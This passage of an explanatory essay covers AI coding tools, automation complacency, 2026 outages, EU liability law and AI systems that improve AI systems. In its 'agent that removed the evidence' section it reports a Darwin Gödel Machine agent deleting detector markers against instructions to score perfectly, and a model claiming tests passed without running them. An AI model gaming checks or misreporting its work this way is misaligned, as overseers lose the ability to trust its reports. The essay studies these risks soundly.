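If code and human effort both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but the ceiling exists for any weights as long as the elasticity of substitution is below one. AI can raise the ceiling by taking over some of the human effort, such as code review.

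Releases may also be a slow or poor measure of progress, since a project can improve a lot between releases. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. Either the additional apps are not very good, or users have not found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where much AI-written code ends up.

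### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people, so the operator of an automated plant has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Taking over is the hardest part of the old job, because it happens only when something unusual has gone wrong. But the operator gets little practice, because the machine now does the routine work through which people used to learn how the plant behaves.

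Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She also doubted that people could monitor the plants well, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person can, the person has no good way to check it beyond judging whether the result looks acceptable.

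Psychologists call the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it is usually right automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automatic system while doing several other flight tasks on a simulator. The participants missed many more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They did well when monitoring was their only task. A developer who approves agents' pull requests between other jobs is closer to the situation with several tasks.

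Unlike power plant operators, code reviewers don't have to respond within seconds. They can run tests or ask for an explanation before responding to a pull request. But when a running system fails, engineers have to act quickly. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's article, described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### Do developers still notice and learn?

Experiments on code review show mild complacency. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experienced developers review programs with or without an automated review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They found a larger number of minor problems than the other developers, but they did not find a larger number of serious ones or save time. Companies that add an AI reviewer to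 reduce their staff's workload should not expect people to find the problems it misses.

In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, reported in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), professional software engineers used an unfamiliar code library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score about as well as the group without AI, while those who handed over the work scored lower. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the difference may exist because keener learners asked more questions.

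In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. On one task, the AI group worked for an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 minutes for the group without AI. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 85% of the other group. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group. People can be expected to remember less of what they did not write, but programmers need to know what is in a program to repair it.

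AI does not always make people learn less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those who had used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. Here too, people who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, and people who had it produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The effect on developers' skills therefore seems to depend a good deal on how they use the tool. These experiments cover days or weeks, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with effects over a career.

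*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2% of the developers surveyed named loss of skills as a challenge and 73.7% named over-dependence on AI. These figures measure developers' concerns, not how much skill they have lost. Of the 20 people interviewed for the same study, 19 said they try to understand an unfamiliar task before giving it to AI. One interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting AI-written code without reviewing it properly.

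He and colleagues also mention a controlled experiment in which developers extended programs that others had written with or without AI. It found no sign that the AI-assisted programs were harder to maintain.

### Two outages in 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed several times within a week. During the worst failure, which lasted almost six hours, customers could not buy anything or see prices. The official cause was a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

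The Financial Times reported that AI was involved, citing a briefing for a meeting of Amazon's engineers that described a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes", as quoted in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. According to Fortune (2026), somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw that version too. The newspaper also reported that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes from then on.

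Amazon rejected most of this in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the engineering team's error and its own systems, which had let the error spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules and said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

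The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code if an engineer makes it on an AI tool's advice. That would fit both the original briefing and Amazon's statement about the one incident, but it would not explain a trend of such incidents. Nobody outside Amazon can settle the rest, because the company has not published the underlying reports. Even by Amazon's account, someone trusted a plausible answer without checking it, which is the kind of mistake complacency produces.

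Surveys by companies that sell testing or monitoring tools are no better as evidence. The companies often ask engineers whether AI-written code has caused outages, and many say yes. But the companies profit from this worry, and they rarely include a comparable count of outages from human-written code.

Large outages also happen without AI agents. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online and the services that depend on it went down worldwide for almost 24 hours. Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations. Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026).

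*Microsoft Outage Explained* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports Microsoft's later explanation of the outage. An update in July had put a bug into the servers that direct network traffic. The bug did no harm until Microsoft installed newer servers with more processor cores, which increased the load. A routine change then sent more traffic to the affected servers. As some of them failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too. To catch the bug in July, a reviewer would have had to foresee a load that did not yet exist. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of the outage, but that does not establish that a person wrote the faulty update.

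### Who answers for the faults

Under European Union law, a company that sells faulty software cannot escape responsibility by showing that an AI wrote it. The most relevant recent laws are the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

The Cyber Resilience Act came into force on 10 December 2024 and takes effect in stages. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not most ordinary websites. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also design their products to be secure, deliver them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must take care over components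 from other suppliers, which would include a package that an agent has added. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The revised Product Liability Directive has been in force since December 2024. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. It defines software as a product, which the 1985 directive had left in doubt. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the generated code in a cruise control made a car speed up and crash, the victim could claim from the carmaker even if engineers had reviewed the code thoroughly. The supplier of the cruise control could be liable too.

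Proving a defect in complicated software can be very hard, especially if nobody at the company understands the code. A court may therefore presume a defect when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. It may also do so when the company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered. The company can argue in its defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. It would not be enough for the company to show that its own reviewers were too busy to find the fault.

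The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a business's lost sales. A shop that could not take orders during an outage would normally have to rely on its contract with the software company. Contracts will probably also decide most disputes between a software company and the supplier of its coding agent, since the directive has no specific rules for tools that write code.

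## What changes when AI systems write the code of AI systems?

The companies that sell coding agents also use them on their own software, including the software that trains the next model. "AI that improves itself" can mean several things, depending on what the AI changes.

| What the AI changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code, such as the harness around a language model | The model | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
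| The software or hardware that trains or runs models | What the program computes, if the change is correct | AlphaEvolve's work for Gemini |
| The design and training of a new model | Possibly nothing | None without human direction so far |

In the last row, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, which Anthropic calls "recursive self-improvement". The company says nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable. The rows also differ in how people can check the result. If an agent rewrites a training program to run faster, engineers can compare the new program with the old one. A new model is meant to behave differently from the old one, so comparing the two can't show whether the new model is right.

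### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function. The utility function measures the success the program can expect, typically as the expected sum of all rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

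The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now gives a higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one.

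Some of these proofs could be easy. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that the proof searcher will use for years, and installing it takes a second. The machine doesn't have to calculate exactly how much time the rewrite will save, only prove that it will save more than a second.

Most useful changes to a coding agent are harder to judge. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which may confuse an agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. A proof that a change helps would need axioms that describe the language model, with its billions of numbers, and the tasks that users will give it. Nobody knows how to write those axioms. Even with them, a machine with unlimited time might have to ignore some real improvements, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes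 arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

This limit did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought that people could do little either when no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt changes without proof because the changes worked when they tried them. A proof would also show only that a change is good according to the utility function, whether or not anyone wants the result. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by repeating a single action forever, as fast as possible, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

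### Test scores instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark score. Its coding agents can edit their own harness, a Python program, but not their language model. The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance and a large number of offspring lowers it, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
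2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries ten tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. The first agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, but a later one could replace a single passage. After another change, the agent made several attempts and a language model chose the best.

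The score that guides the search is somewhat too high. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The search probably favoured agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

Much of the improvement was real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks they used, while the first agent solved 19.0%.

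They also tested whether it helped to have the improved agents make the changes. In one comparison, the original agent made every change, and progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. But the model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents never changed, so the system was improving only one part of itself.

### The agent that removed the evidence

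During this work, Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, but it had not run any. The researchers started a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this.

The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations, and up to one more for real tool use. One agent reached an average of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the model's text.

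Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the underlying fault remained. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden. Hiding it was not enough here, because the agents could still edit the code that added the markers.

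### What came next in 2026

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for turning logs into proposed features, and the agents could not change it. The system also relied on coding tasks requiring skills similar to those needed to edit an agent. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. Their system combines the part that does the task with the part that makes the changes, and it can rewrite both. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the earlier system's. On predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, its score rose from 0 to 0.71 out of 1. The initial zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had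 adapted to the task scored 0.59, which was not a statistically significant difference from 0.71.

Systems that had practised on papers and simulated robots were much better than untrained ones at producing agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Agents from the older system showed little such benefit. The new systems had learned general techniques, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking their performance. Even so, Zhang and colleagues write in the November 2026 version that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The language models, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents were still fixed.

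Other researchers changed how the search uses its records. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by all its descendants, because a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares several attempts before it changes its code. For example, suppose an agent fails one task that depends on ten parts of its program and another that shares only three of those parts. If the same fault caused both failures, the agent only has to examine those three parts.

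With this method, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot without any change to the model. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The software around a model can clearly make a large difference, but these scores leave almost no room for gains on the benchmark.

### Faster training for the next model

Google has also used AlphaEvolve, which wrote Google's data-centre heuristic, to improve the software that trains its Gemini models. One target was a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a processor. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it had helped to train its own successors, though only by making the training faster.

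Speeding up one part of a process may do little for the whole, as the gap between 23% and 1% shows. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so if that saves 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. Google says optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI processors, and had added one of AlphaEvolve's circuits to the next generation. Google measured all these gains itself. As in superoptimization, the old kernel or circuit serves as the specification.

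### How Anthropic measures Claude's research

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same optimization task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

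Anthropic warns that these are not speed-ups of real training. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have probably worked far more on the code for a large model. The test is more useful for comparing models on one task. Anthropic's article doesn't describe the correctness checks, which matter a great deal in a test of speed, as Sakana AI's experience with its evaluator showed.

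In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

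Claude's judgment about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time, but this overstates its judgment because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

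In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. That was true of 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

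Anthropic based the index on its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI assess AI-produced work. No standard method exists yet, so other companies' figures might not be comparable. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

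### How a fault could reach the next model

Suppose an agent writes this code to reward a new model during training on programming problems:

```
try:
    failures = run_tests(program)
except Exception:
    failures = 0
reward = 1 if failures == 0 else 0
```

The model earns a reward of 1 if its program fails no tests. The `except` lines keep a crash during testing from stopping a long training run. But they count a crash as zero failures, so a program that crashes the tests earns the full reward. Training then makes the new model more likely to write such programs.

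If developers use the new model to write the training code for its successor, its bad habits may affect that code too, even if nobody copies the five lines above. The fault has moved from code that people can read into the numbers of a trained model, where they can't easily find it. Thompson's corrupted compiler also passed a hidden fault to its successors, but this one could be an accident rather than something somebody planned.

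Tests might catch the mistake, unless the same agent wrote them and overlooked crashes there too. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a worse possibility, that a system under pressure to score well disables part of the check. Claude writes and reviews so much of Anthropic's code that it probably wrote some of the software that evaluates new models, though Anthropic does not report how much.

People can examine only a small part of what these agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them.

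A proof could rule out some faults in the training code. A simple training step changes each number in a model, called a weight, as follows:

`new weight = old weight - 0.01 * gradient`

A training step uses the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as a weight changes, to adjust that weight. With a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. If an agent rewrites this step to run faster, a verifier could prove that the new version gives the same result for every weight and gradient. Such a proof would be useful, but it would not show whether the trained model reports its test results honestly. Proving that would require a formal definition of honesty that covers every request the model might receive. Nobody has one, so developers have to test a sample of the model's behavior.

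Narrower rules are easier to guarantee. For instance, software outside the model can stop an agent from writing to any folder but its own, whatever the model outputs.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their own agents. Anthropic says that the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions "could compound as the models build their successors". But it also considers the possibility that capable, well-behaved models would find better ways to make their successors safe. Neither describes a real case in which a fault grew worse from one trained model to the next, so it is unclear how likely this is.

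### Fifty steps at 99%

Even a small risk per step can become large over many steps. Suppose each of 50 steps preserves some desirable property, such as honest reporting of test results, with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all 50 preserve it is

`0.99^50 ≈ 0.61`

so the property fails somewhere along the way in about 39% of cases.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If all failures had the same cause, such as a misleading sentence in instructions that every step uses, the steps would all fail or all succeed, and the probability of success would be 99%. If no two steps ever failed in the same series, it would be 50%. A failure rate of 1% per step is therefore compatible with a probability of success anywhere from 50% to 99%.

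Checks between steps can make a great difference. Suppose developers check the result of every step and repeat the step whenever they find a fault:

| Share of faults that each check catches | Chance that the property survives all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

Running the same check several times may not help. If a check misses half of the faults because it cannot detect them, the figure remains 78% however often developers repeat the check, and a different kind of check would be more useful. The table also assumes that the checks keep working. If one step introduces a fault that disables the later checks, as removing the markers did, the remaining steps have no protection.

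The 99% is only an example, because nobody has measured such a rate for models that build their successors. The calculation also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier fault.

### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the essay called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development. In the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

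Anthropic expects rapid progress because, it argues, AI research rarely depends on brilliant new ideas. The company says most of the work is making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. It adds that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that each Claude could "in the near future" build the next one.

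But faster work on some tasks does not speed up research by the same factor. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the total time. In practice, Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, but people still have to choose directions and review results, and experiments need time on expensive computers. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. The estimate also covers output on individual projects, not the rate at which models improve.

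In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the acceleration could sustain itself. They model AI progress as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Multiplying these elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

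Suppose an outside improvement makes AI 10% better. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, that leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain levels off at about 20%. If the strength is 1.2, the further gains are 12%, 14.4%, and so on, and they keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

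This does not contradict the claim that AI is already speeding up its own development. In the example, a loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the effect of every outside improvement without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a number that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements amplify each other from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so fast progress alone can't settle the dispute.

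Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI may improve on AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. A model that makes a small training program 52 times as fast may be no better at deciding what to train. They list measurements that AI companies could make and publish to improve these estimates. Anthropic's index is a start, but it measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which could rise without the next model arriving any sooner.
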